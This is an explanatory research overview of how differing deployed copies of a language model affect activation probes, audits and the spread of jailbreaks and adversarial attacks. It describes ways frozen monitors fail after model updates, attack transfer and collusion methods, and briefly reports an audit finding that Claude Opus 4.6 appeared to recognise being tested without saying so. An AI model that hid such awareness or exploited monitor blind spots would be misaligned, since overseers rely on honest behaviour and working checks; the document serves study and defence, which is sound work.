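# Does giving each deployment a different version of a model's internals undermine interpretability and auditing?

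## What differs between deployed copies, and what does an audit assume stays the same?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A company usually runs many copies of a trained model, on its own servers, through cloud providers and sometimes on customers' devices, and their weights can differ. For example, one customer may want a version trained further on legal documents. A hosting firm may round the weights to save memory. A developer may want every copy to be different so that an attack that works on one fails on the others.

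The *reference model* is the version that the developer used to build its safety tools and that auditors checked. A *variant* is a deployed copy whose weights differ from the reference model's. *Diversification* means making copies differ on purpose, for security or for a customer. Many newer safety tools examine a model's intermediate calculations and were fitted to the reference model's weights. Whether such a tool still works on a variant depends on what differs.

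### Activations and probes

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an *activation*, a vector that is typically thousands of numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream* and passes that sum to the next layer. Most probes take the residual stream as input.

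A *linear probe* is about the simplest tool that can get something useful out of an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

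Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers, and a probe for harmful requests has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A request for a sourdough recipe produces the activation (0.2, 1.0, 0.4). The total is 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.4, and the score is 0.20. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's email produces (1.5, 0.3, 0.8), which gives a total of 3.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.1 and a score of 0.89. The probe works because the first number happens to be high for harmful requests in this model. If a copy kept the same information in the third number, the same w would still put its largest weight on the first.

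To act on a score, the operator needs a *threshold*, the minimum score at which the probe flags an input. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the email request but not the baker's prompt. At 0.15 it flags both, and the baker's prompt becomes a false positive. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags at a given threshold. It has to be very low in practice, because on a service with ten million harmless prompts a day, a rate of 1% means 100,000 false alarms.

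Researchers often summarise a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC ignores the threshold, which matters a good deal for variants. Suppose every total in one variant comes out 3 higher. The email request still scores above the sourdough, so the AUC is still 1, but both prompts now pass the 0.5 threshold (at 0.99 and 0.83) and the probe flags both. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues rejected the ordinary AUC for a related reason. It is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates, so they used a version that concentrates on rates between 0.1% and 10%.

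### Probes in production

Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the multiplication. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the cost of screening one Claude model's inputs with a smaller Claude model at about 25% of the larger model's running cost. Their linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the main model's size, at almost no added cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

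*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind the misuse-detection probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. The probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The team's chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test data, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, and it cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either one alone, although the error bars are wide.

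Building the probe took more work than anyone would want to repeat for each customer. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled attack prompts, along with harmless security questions that resemble them. For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also ran an automated search through about 2,500 designs. When they set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

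The Gemini results also show that a probe can easily fail even when the model stays the same. A plain linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold, so the team looked for better designs instead. A variant of the model gives a probe another way to fail, because it changes the activations even when the input is the same.

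Anthropic built a similar system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which a linear probe screens all traffic and only suspicious exchanges go to a heavier second stage. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If the probe stops working on some variant of the model and nobody notices, the second stage never receives the attacks it is meant to catch.

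### What an audit takes for granted

A *black-box audit* uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box audit* also uses its weights or activations. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic considers white-box audits increasingly urgent because newer models work through more of a problem without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning reveal less of that work.

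Probes are one of several white-box tools. A *sparse autoencoder* is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. An *activation reader* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports the use of such a reader in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The reader turned up cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not say so. The tool has two parts, one that turns activations into text and one that turns the text back into activations. Both began as copies of the audited model, so the tool is tied very closely to that model's weights.

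Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, states the underlying assumption. Let φ(x) be the activation that the reference model computes for prompt x, and φ′(x) the activation that the variant computes at the same layer. The developer trains a probe h on φ(x) and then keeps it fixed (a *frozen probe*). All the evidence that h works concerns h(φ(x)), but the deployed system computes h(φ′(x)). Duan calls the belief that h(φ(x)) can stand in for h(φ′(x)) an "implicit contract".

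That contract can break in several ways. The variant may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, in which case no probe will find it. It may have kept the distinction but moved it to a different direction in the activation, so that the old probe fails but a new one would work. Or the direction may have stayed the same while the scores shifted up or down, as in the sourdough example, in which case the operator needs only a new threshold. These repairs take very different amounts of work, and an auditor can't tell from a drop in AUC alone whether the variant lost the distinction or moved it.

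Black-box auditors make the weaker assumption that the served copy gives the same answers as the copy they tested. Their results still apply if the two copies store information in different places, but not if someone has altered the served copy to respond differently.

### Three ways for copies to differ

**Re-encoding** changes a model's weights and internal coordinates but not its outputs. An engineer can swap two units in one layer, swap the matching weights in the next, and get a model that answers every prompt exactly as before. Scaling and rotation can also change the coordinates while preserving the outputs. *Origin Tracer* (2025), a paper on tracing where fine-tuned models came from, treats reordering of this kind as a way to protect intellectual property and notes that it hinders direct comparison between models. Whoever holds the record of the changes, called the *key*, can undo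 them.

Keyed re-encoding is mainly a research proposal. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026), the client secretly shuffles the model's vocabulary and applies secret matrices to its input and output weights, so that a remote server can run the model without seeing the client's plain text. The scheme also adds noise to the weights, so its outputs only approximate the original model's. *Amulet* (2025) masks and permutes a transformer's weights to protect models that run on users' own devices. *LLA* (2025) ties the key to the chip, and the model's outputs deteriorate without the key. These schemes are meant to keep text or weights secret. Stopping an attack prompt from working on many copies is a different goal. If the copies answer every prompt identically, an attack prompt that works on one will work on all of them.

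**Fine-tuning and compression** are common. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as a firm's support conversations. LoRA, a popular low-cost method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. The operator can load the adapter at run time or merge it into the model. Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Hosting companies openly sell modified models. In July 2026, for example, the catalogue of Telnyx (2026) included GLM-5.2-FP8, an 8-bit version of an open model. Duan describes deployed models as routinely quantised, fine-tuned or served with adapters while the probe stays frozen. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise describes monitors that developers train once and then keep fixed.

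Fine-tuning and quantisation belong together because both start from the reference model and neither is meant to confuse an attacker or an auditor. But fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, while quantisation is meant to preserve it, and both studies found that fine-tuning degrades frozen probes much more than quantisation does.

**Models built or altered to respond differently to attacks** are the third kind. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a seller who supplies an image classifier to many buyers, one of them malicious. The malicious buyer uses the copy in their own car to find an altered road sign that fools it, then puts the sign where another buyer will drive past. If the copies are identical, the sign is certain to work. So the seller rewrites the weights of each copy to create different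 weak spots. One method adds steep artificial bumps and holes to the classifier's scores, in different places for each buyer. The attacker's search leads to the nearest one and returns an input that is unlikely to fool anybody else's copy. This is also a research proposal, tested on image classifiers.

Language models can differ in this way without anyone rewriting them. *Jailbreaks* are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its training taught it to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports on 150 small models, which the researchers made by varying the random seed of the initial training, the seed of the later safety training, or both. Models from separate initial runs tended to break on different prompts, even with the same data and safety training. Two models that differed only in the seed of their safety training broke on nearly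 the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their rates of non-refusal.

As that last figure shows, two copies can have different weights and still look almost the same to an attacker, so "different weights" is not a single property. A customer's fine-tune may well change a model more than a new seed does, because it uses new data. The size of that change has to be measured for each variant.

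### Where security and auditing collide

The conflict starts from a similarity between safety tools and attacks. Both are expensive to find and almost free to reuse.

Suppose a probe costs C to build and test, and a company serves N variants. The Gemini work gives an idea of what goes into C. If one probe works on all the variants, the company pays C once. If every variant needs its own probe, it pays N × C. If the company can repair the original probe for each variant at a cost of r, it pays C + N × r. With thousands of customers, whether the company can afford this depends mainly on r.

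The same calculation applies to an attacker. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, people attacking an older safeguard reported an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Against a stronger safeguard, testers found one such jailbreak, after 100 hours. If all copies and their safeguards are identical, a jailbreak found on one copy works on every other. *Attack transfer* is how well an attack found on one model works on another. When it is low, the attacker has to start again, or nearly so, for each new target.

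Developers therefore usually have a reason to make copies differ, which makes attacks harder, and a reason to keep them alike, which makes monitoring easier. An outside auditor is in a worse position because they may have examined only the reference model and may not know how many variants exist.

However, a change that makes attacks harder does not have to make audits harder to the same degree. Re-encoding changes where a model keeps its information, which is bad for a probe, but it doesn't change how the model responds to text, so the same jailbreaks still work. A developer could in principle do the reverse and change a model's vulnerabilities while keeping the directions that its probes read. The developer also has the reference model, every variant and any keys, and can compare activations on the same prompts, while an attacker who rents access through an interface can do none of this.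 So a given change might make attacks much harder and audits only slightly harder, or the other way round. Finding out requires measuring both effects on the same variants.

Such measurements are scarce. Zhang and colleagues measured whether attacks carried over between copies, but not whether any monitoring tool did. Duan measured frozen probes across 2,520 combinations of model, update and probe, but did not test whether the same updates made attacks harder to reuse. The newest literature also focuses on probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites at least five studies from 2026, including Duan's, on whether probes still work after a change of model.

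Florencio and Barton (2025) ran one of the few studies of how obfuscation affects interpretability, *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*. They shuffled the vocabulary of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, trained a new copy on the shuffled tokens, and compared it with the standard model on a task of working out which of two people receives an object. The activity of individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) looked very different, while the broad flow of computation from layer to layer remained. But the new copy learned from different data and from a fresh random start, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shuffle from that of training a second model. Florencio and Barton measured changes in interpretability but did not test the scheme's security.

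## Does giving each user a different model stop attacks from spreading?

Giving each user a different model stops attacks from spreading to some extent. On small image classifiers, researchers have made copies so different that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks found on one copy worked on another. This protection weakens when the attacker has several copies, and the evidence from language models is much less encouraging. The differences that companies already create by fine-tuning do little to stop an attacker who plans for them.

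### The monoculture argument

In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because one exploit can take down most computers when most of them run the same software. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They call it a *vulnerability monoculture* when models share the same weaknesses, however strong each model is by itself. They think one is forming even among competing developers, who use similar data, architectures and training recipes, and often train on the outputs of the same few leading models. The extreme case is a single company deploying identical copies of one model.

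Suppose a company runs N copies of a model, and an attack found on one copy works on any other with probability t. On average, the attack then works on 1 + (N − 1) × t copies. With 1,000 identical copies, t is 1 and the attack works on all of them. If t is 7%, it works on about 71, and if t is 0.5%, it works on about 6.

The 1 in that formula is the attacker's own copy, which diversification doesn't protect. Diversification can protect other users, such as a driver whose car passes an altered road sign, or a firm whose email assistant reads a message that an attacker perfected on their own copy of the assistant. It can't stop someone who wants a forbidden answer for themselves, because they only have to break their own copy. At most, it stops them from posting a prompt online that works for everybody else.

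The copies also have to differ in ways that affect how they fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 language models in pairs and measured how much more often than chance both gave the same wrong answer. When they grouped pairs by how similar the meaning of their responses was, this score barely changed, from 0.141 for the most similar fifth to 0.139 for the least similar. When they instead compared the order and patterning of the text, using a compression program, the score fell from 0.167 to 0.086. They studied ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but a security team could easily count a difference that has nothing to do with how its models fail.

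### Replication attacks and rewritten copies

Zhang and colleagues consider a seller who supplies an image classifier to many buyers. In what they call a *replication attack*, a malicious buyer uses their own copy to prepare an attack on another buyer's copy. The attacker can query their own copy around a million times but sees only the class it predicts, such as "stop sign". They can try an image on the victim's copy only once or a few times. Training a new classifier for every buyer from a different random seed helps somewhat but is expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead propose training once and then rewriting each copy.

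Their best method adds a second set of scores to the classifier's own:

new scores = (M(x) + R(x)) / total

Here x is the image, M(x) is the original classifier's list of scores for the possible classes, and R(x) is a list that depends on a secret seed, different for each buyer. Dividing by the total keeps the scores on the same scale. R is very sensitive to tiny changes in the image, so an attacker who looks for the smallest alteration that changes their own copy's answer mostly affects R(x) and barely affects M(x). The victim's copy has a different R, so the altered image usually has no effect on it.

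Another method takes less compute and makes each class's score depend on another's. The seller shuffles the original scores, multiplies them by a constant and adds the results to the original scores. Suppose the original classifier gives a stop sign 0.96 and two other signs 0.02 each, and the constant is 0.8. In one copy, the stop sign's score rises by 0.8 × 0.02 to about 0.98 and another sign's rises by 0.8 × 0.96 to about 0.79, so the stop sign still has the highest score. To change the answer, an attacker has to lower two original scores at once, and which two depends on the copy.

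Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on German traffic signs with three standard attacks. The figures are the share of successful attacks on one copy that also worked on another.

| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Shuffled scores added | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Secret second scores added | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
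| Trained separately, secret second scores added | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The headline result for rewriting is 0.5% under HopSkipJump, compared with 6.5% (in the abstract) or 7.0% (in the results table) for separately trained copies. But rewriting did slightly worse than separate training against GeoDA, so a seller who had tested only the other two attacks would have overestimated its protection. The shuffling method did worse than separate training against all three attacks.

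Rewriting a model takes the seller little extra storage or time and barely lowers accuracy. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 95.8% to 95.3%. In a comparison on ordinary photographs, each rewritten copy needed 2 kilobytes of extra storage and 0.4 milliseconds of extra time per image, while a separately trained copy took more than an hour to train and 78 megabytes to store. Someone other than the seller would have to pay for auditing copies that respond differently to attacks.

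The results call for caution because the attacker's own copy stayed easy to break, with HopSkipJump succeeding on 96.4% of signs. Every rewritten copy also still contains the original classifier, M, so an attack that shifts M's output far enough should work on all of them. Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks from a public toolbox at its default settings, whereas an attacker who knew about R would look for ways around it.

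### Attackers with more than one copy

An attacker could try to get around R by buying several subscriptions, which Zhang and colleagues call *collusion*. The colluders average the outputs of all their copies, so that the secret scores partly cancel out, and search for an image that fools the average. They keep only images that also fool each copy separately. The success rate on the victim's copy rose steadily with the number of colluders, although rewriting plus separate training still protected better than separate training alone. The test was fairly demanding because it assumed that the colluders had reconstructed the copies' weights.

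A developer can also train copies from the start to have different weaknesses. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained small sets of image classifiers together. At each step, they found the small change to an image that would most increase one model's error, and penalised the other models if the changed image increased their error too. Each model should end up vulnerable to attacks made against it but not to attacks made against the others.

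The defence worked well against an attacker who had only one model. In a set of three, the models correctly classified 95.8% of images carrying attacks built on another member of the set. In a set of eight, they classified 89.9% correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a percentage point of a normal model's. A side experiment showed that models can differ greatly by a reasonable mathematical measure and still be vulnerable to the same attacks. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the models only to have different gradients (the directions in which small changes raise the error), accuracy under transferred attacks was 21%. Adding the direct penalty on transfer raised it to 96.2%.

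An attacker who holds several of the models can build an attack that defeats those models but has little effect on the rest. In a set of four, an attack built on three reduced their accuracy to zero, while the fourth still got 96.9% right. An attack built on all four defeated every model in the set.

So the number of models matters, and joint training keeps it small. The number of ordered pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of models, from 6 pairs for three models to 56 for eight. With more than five models, Abdelnabi and Fritz got poor results from training on every pair at once, so they switched to three randomly chosen models at each step. In a review of this work, Zhang and colleagues counted two models in one study and six in Abdelnabi and Fritz's, though a version of the second study goes up to eight.

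Eight models is not many for a company with a million customers. If the company assigns them at random, about 125,000 customers will have the same one as the attacker. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts will need about 22, on average, to see all eight.

A company could instead run one version at a time and replace it when it leaks. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) made such replacements by adding artificial images to the training data. The images' features differed for each version and were unlike those of any real image. They trained 50 candidates and picked a sequence of eight. On a standard set of small photographs, attacks built on one version worked on another 19% of the time on average. But an attacker who has obtained every earlier version can use all of them at once, so each leak makes the next replacement less useful,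 even with a filter designed to detect attacks built on the leaked versions. By the eighth version, such attacks succeeded 75.2% of the time without the filter and 22.5% with it.

### How many different versions are practical?

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues had considered this earlier in *Sitatapatra* (2019), for cheap devices such as security cameras. A burglar can't test attacks on the camera in a bank vault, but can buy a home camera that runs the same classifier and test them on that. Their system gives each network a secret formula, which they call a key. This key changes how the network responds to attacks, unlike the keys used in re-encoding.

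One of their formulas is 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is a single number in the network's activations. If x is 0.2, the left side is 5.68 and the value is allowed. If x is 0.5, the left side is 7 and the value is forbidden. Training penalises forbidden values until ordinary images almost never produce them. An attack image made on a network with another key may still produce them, in which case the device raises an alarm. The key also sets random scaling factors inside the network, which are meant to stop attacks made on one network from working on another.

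The alarm caught crude attacks much more reliably than subtle ones. On the network where it did best, it caught more than 95% of images from one family of attacks that heavily alter the picture. A subtler attack cut the second network's accuracy from about 94% to 61% but set off the alarm in only 0.3% of cases. The keys also had to differ substantially. Attacks made on a network with the key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost as well on a network whose key had a 3 in place of the 4, so there are far fewer useful keys than possible formulas.

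The alarm is relevant to auditing because it is a monitor that reads activations. It works on a diversified copy because its designers knew the key. When the keys were well separated, Shumailov and colleagues could also often identify the network an attack had been built on, with about 90% precision for the simplest attack. A company could use this to find the customer responsible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the same use for their rewritten copies.

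Shumailov and colleagues thought a separate key for every cheap device was impractical, because each key needs its own training. They recommended giving each bank its own key and dividing mass-market devices into perhaps several dozen families, as some makers of pay-TV cards had done. A company that follows this advice ends up with groups of identical copies, which an average transfer rate describes poorly.

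### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure better suited to groups of models, called *systemic adversarial robustness*. It is the smallest number of different attack inputs needed to break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs works on it. A low value means a few attacks are enough to break the chosen share. If no set of inputs can do so, the value is 1.

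An attacker who wants to break 85% of a pool of 20 models must break 17 of them. If all 20 are identical, one input is enough, and the value is 1/20 = 0.05. If no two models share a weakness, the attacker needs 17 inputs, and the value is 17/20 = 0.85.

If the pool consists of four families of five identical models, three inputs break only 15 models. The attacker needs a fourth to reach 17, so the value is 4/20 = 0.20. If the pool instead has one family of nine and 11 models that share nothing with any other, the first input breaks nine models. The attacker needs eight more inputs to reach 17, so the value is 9/20 = 0.45.

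| Pool of 20 models | Average transfer | Inputs to break 17 | Value | Inputs to break all 20 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 100% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Four families of five | 21% | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| One family of nine, 11 unrelated | 19% | 9 | 0.45 | 12 | 0.60 |
| All unrelated | 0% | 17 | 0.85 | 20 | 1.00 |

The two middle pools have almost the same average transfer rate, but breaking every model takes 4 attacks in one and 12 in the other. At 27 hours per jailbreak, the time testers reported for one older safeguard, that would take 108 hours in the first pool and 324 in the second.

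Finding the minimum number of inputs for real models is usually impossible, since nobody can list every attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat on the rest. If each search found the best input, this method would overstate the minimum by a factor of at most 3.8 for a target of 17 models. Real searches miss attacks, and the error this adds has no general limit. Their figures are therefore upper bounds, and a better attacker may need fewer inputs.

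The first test used three pools of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the models differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second pool also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. When the attacker could make only small changes to the image, the third pool was clearly harder to break than the other two. Changing only the random seed, which is the easiest way to make copies differ, was the least effective method in this test.

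Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained every model in the diverse pool further on labels from a single teacher model, a process called *distillation*. Afterward, substantially fewer attacks were needed to break 85% of the pool, but each model on its own was hardly any easier to break, so testing the models separately would have missed the change.

They repeated the exercise with language models. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both learned first from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and then from that of a Claude model. These are the average numbers of attack inputs needed to break every model in the pool for a given harmful request:

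| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

After both rounds, a single input was nearly always enough to break half of the six-model pool. The teacher for these figures was probably Claude Opus 4.6, which appears in the paper's abstract, experiments section and results table. But Opus 4.5 appears as the teacher in the introduction and parts of the appendix, and it was also used in a separate test on models that other people had distilled.

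Part of the fall may come from distillation weakening each model individually, rather than from shared weaknesses. A third pool, of ten small language models, helps to separate the two effects. After its models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the pool's systemic robustness at the 85% level fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The six-model pool is also an unusual test of safety, because its original members were base models without safety training.

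### Do jailbreaks carry over between fine-tunes of one model?

The models in those pools started from different base models and were later trained with the same teacher model. A company's variants usually start from the same base model, so attacks should spread between them even more easily.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks built on a model also work on fine-tuned versions of it. They took eight openly released chat models with up to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each in five ways, on general instructions, programming or school mathematics. The attacker has the original model's weights but can't query the fine-tuned version. The researchers built jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on the original and counted how many worked on both models.

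A well-known automated attack succeeded between 9.4% and 39.6% of the time, depending on the original model, with an average of about 22%. The same attack averaged about 50% when the researchers ran it directly on the fine-tuned models with full access to their weights, so fine-tuning gave some protection against an attacker who didn't account for it. But Tan and colleagues also designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. It succeeded between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time, and its average of about 76% was higher than the well-known attack's average with full access.

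If each new prompt had an independent 22% chance of working on each fine-tune, an attacker would need eight prompts to break 85% of the fine-tunes. At 76%, two prompts would break about 94%. In practice the attacker would probably need more, because a fine-tune that resists one prompt may well resist similar ones. Even so, an attacker who has the parent model might need only a handful of prompts to break most of a thousand customer fine-tunes.

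That condition holds for every model with published weights. It doesn't hold for a closed model unless the weights leak, so a developer that keeps the reference model secret is better off than these figures suggest. An attacker could still develop prompts through their own account, and those prompts might well work on the developer's other variants, because all of them come from the same initial training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models from separate initial runs broke on different prompts, while models that shared an initial run and differed only in the seed of their safety training broke on nearly the same ones.

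Attacks also spread between unrelated models. *SoK* (2026) compares attack methods across different language models and reports that the most transferable one had an average transfer rate of about 43%. Some methods succeeded more often on the second model than on the one the researchers had built the prompts for. A pixel pattern that fools an image classifier usually exploits some quirk of that one network, whereas many jailbreaks are persuasive or misleading text that may work on any model that has learned to follow instructions.

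Defenders can use transfer too. Tan and colleagues found that a linear probe on the original model's activations could predict whether a jailbreak would carry over to a fine-tune. For one Llama model, the probe's accuracy was about 75% or higher from the middle layers onwards. They also built a defence on this signal and report that it reduces transfer without making the fine-tuned model less useful. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether a small model can give early warning of attacks on a large one, since some jailbreaks work on both. If a developer managed to give every copy different weaknesses, these warnings would be less reliable.

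Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that jailbreaks transfer better when they are strong and the models are similar. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all the pairs. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt in each model, the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models are similar if their lists overlap. Strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models, but in this sample, jailbreaks always transferred to a considerable degree between very similar ones. The link between similarity and transfer seems to be causal, because training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar and jailbreaks transferred better.

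Rotating a model's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change these lists of neighbours, so a copy re-encoded this way counts as identical to the original.

A developer may want variants that share probes but not weaknesses. The easiest way to keep a probe working across variants is to keep their activations similar, but in this sample, models with similar activations always shared jailbreaks. Such variants may still be possible, because a probe needs only one direction to stay in place, while Angell and colleagues compared the arrangement of activations as a whole. Abdelnabi and Fritz also succeeded in training against transfer directly, though only in small image classifiers. It is unclear whether the same can be done in a language model without disturbing the directions its probes use.

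## What does re-encoding the weights protect if the model behaves the same?

Re-encoding can only hinder people who read or edit the weights or activations, and only while they need the key and don't have it. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks or other malicious inputs, because a re-encoded copy responds to every input as the original does. Researchers have proposed using re-encoding to protect stored models against tampering, trace leaked copies and hide activations from outsiders. For some of these purposes, a simpler tool would provide much of the same benefit.

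### How the weights can change while the outputs stay the same

Consider a network that takes two numbers, a and b, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b)

output = 3h₁ − h₂

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a and b are both 1, the hidden activations are (1, 2) and the output is 3 − 2 = 1.

An engineer can swap the two neurons along with their outgoing weights, so the output becomes −h₁ + 3h₂. The hidden activations are now (2, 1), but the output is still −2 + 3 = 1. The engineer can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Doing this to the first neuron in the original network makes h₁ = ReLU(20a − 10b) = 10, and the output is still 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Both changes preserve the output for every input.

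Rotating the hidden neurons doesn't work. Suppose the engineer rotates the two sums by 90 degrees before they reach ReLU, which sends (u, v) to (−v, u). For a = 1 and b = 1, the sums (1, 2) become (−2, 1), and ReLU turns them into (0, 1). For a = 2 and b = 3, the sums (1, 5) become (−5, 1), which ReLU also turns into (0, 1). The original network gives 1 for the first input and −2 for the second. The rotated network has the same hidden activations for both, so no choice of later weights can produce both outputs. This happens because ReLU sets each negative number to zero separately, so rotating the sums first changes what information is lost.

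In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes can pass through various activation functions. ReLU allows reordering and positive scaling, while the sigmoid allows only reordering. They also re-encoded one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The classifier recovered much better from reordering and scaling than from a random rotation.

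A transformer's residual stream is different because the only nonlinear step applied directly to it is normalisation. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its length (up to a constant), and rotation doesn't change length. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). After a 90-degree rotation it is (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6). If the next layer has the weights (1, 2), it computes 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 from the original activation. The engineer rotates the weights the same way, to (−2, 1), so the layer still computes 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

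Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this works for a whole transformer. If x is an activation written as a row and Q is a rotation matrix, whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ, then

RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x)

The engineer multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by Q, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ. All layers add to the same running sum, so they all need the same Q. RMSNorm often has a learned scale for each coordinate, which the engineer has to move into the next matrix before rotating. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction and so rules out arbitrary rotations. The engineer can avoid this restriction by moving the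 subtraction into the preceding matrices.

Ashkboos and colleagues developed this to compress models. They rotate the activations so that the least important coordinates come last, then delete those coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to help models run with 4-bit numbers. A hosting company may therefore rotate a model's internals just to save money, without thinking about security or telling whoever runs the probes.

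Attention allows further changes. Each attention head compares vectors called queries and keys (unrelated to the secret key of a re-encoding), and only their products matter, so an engineer can double all the queries and halve all the keys without changing the result. The table combines the main changes listed in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023).

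| Part of the transformer | Change that preserves the outputs | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons in a feed-forward layer | Reorder them | Scaling needs a function such as ReLU; GELU, a common smooth alternative, doesn't allow it |
| Attention heads | Reorder them | All of a head's weights move together |
| Queries and keys within a head | Apply an invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys | Rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, allows only rotation and scaling within pairs of coordinates |
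| Normalisation scales | Rescale each coordinate and undo it in the next matrix | The next step must be linear |
| Residual stream | Rotate it | One rotation for all layers, after moving the normalisation scales |

There may be others. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives a similar list without claiming it is complete, and notes that some changes depend on the particular weights. For example, if a ReLU neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any values.

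### One attack input still works on every copy

Re-encoded copies share all their jailbreaks, including those an attacker finds using the weights. Automated attacks often search for a prompt by calculating how changes to the prompt would affect the output, and those effects are the same in every copy.

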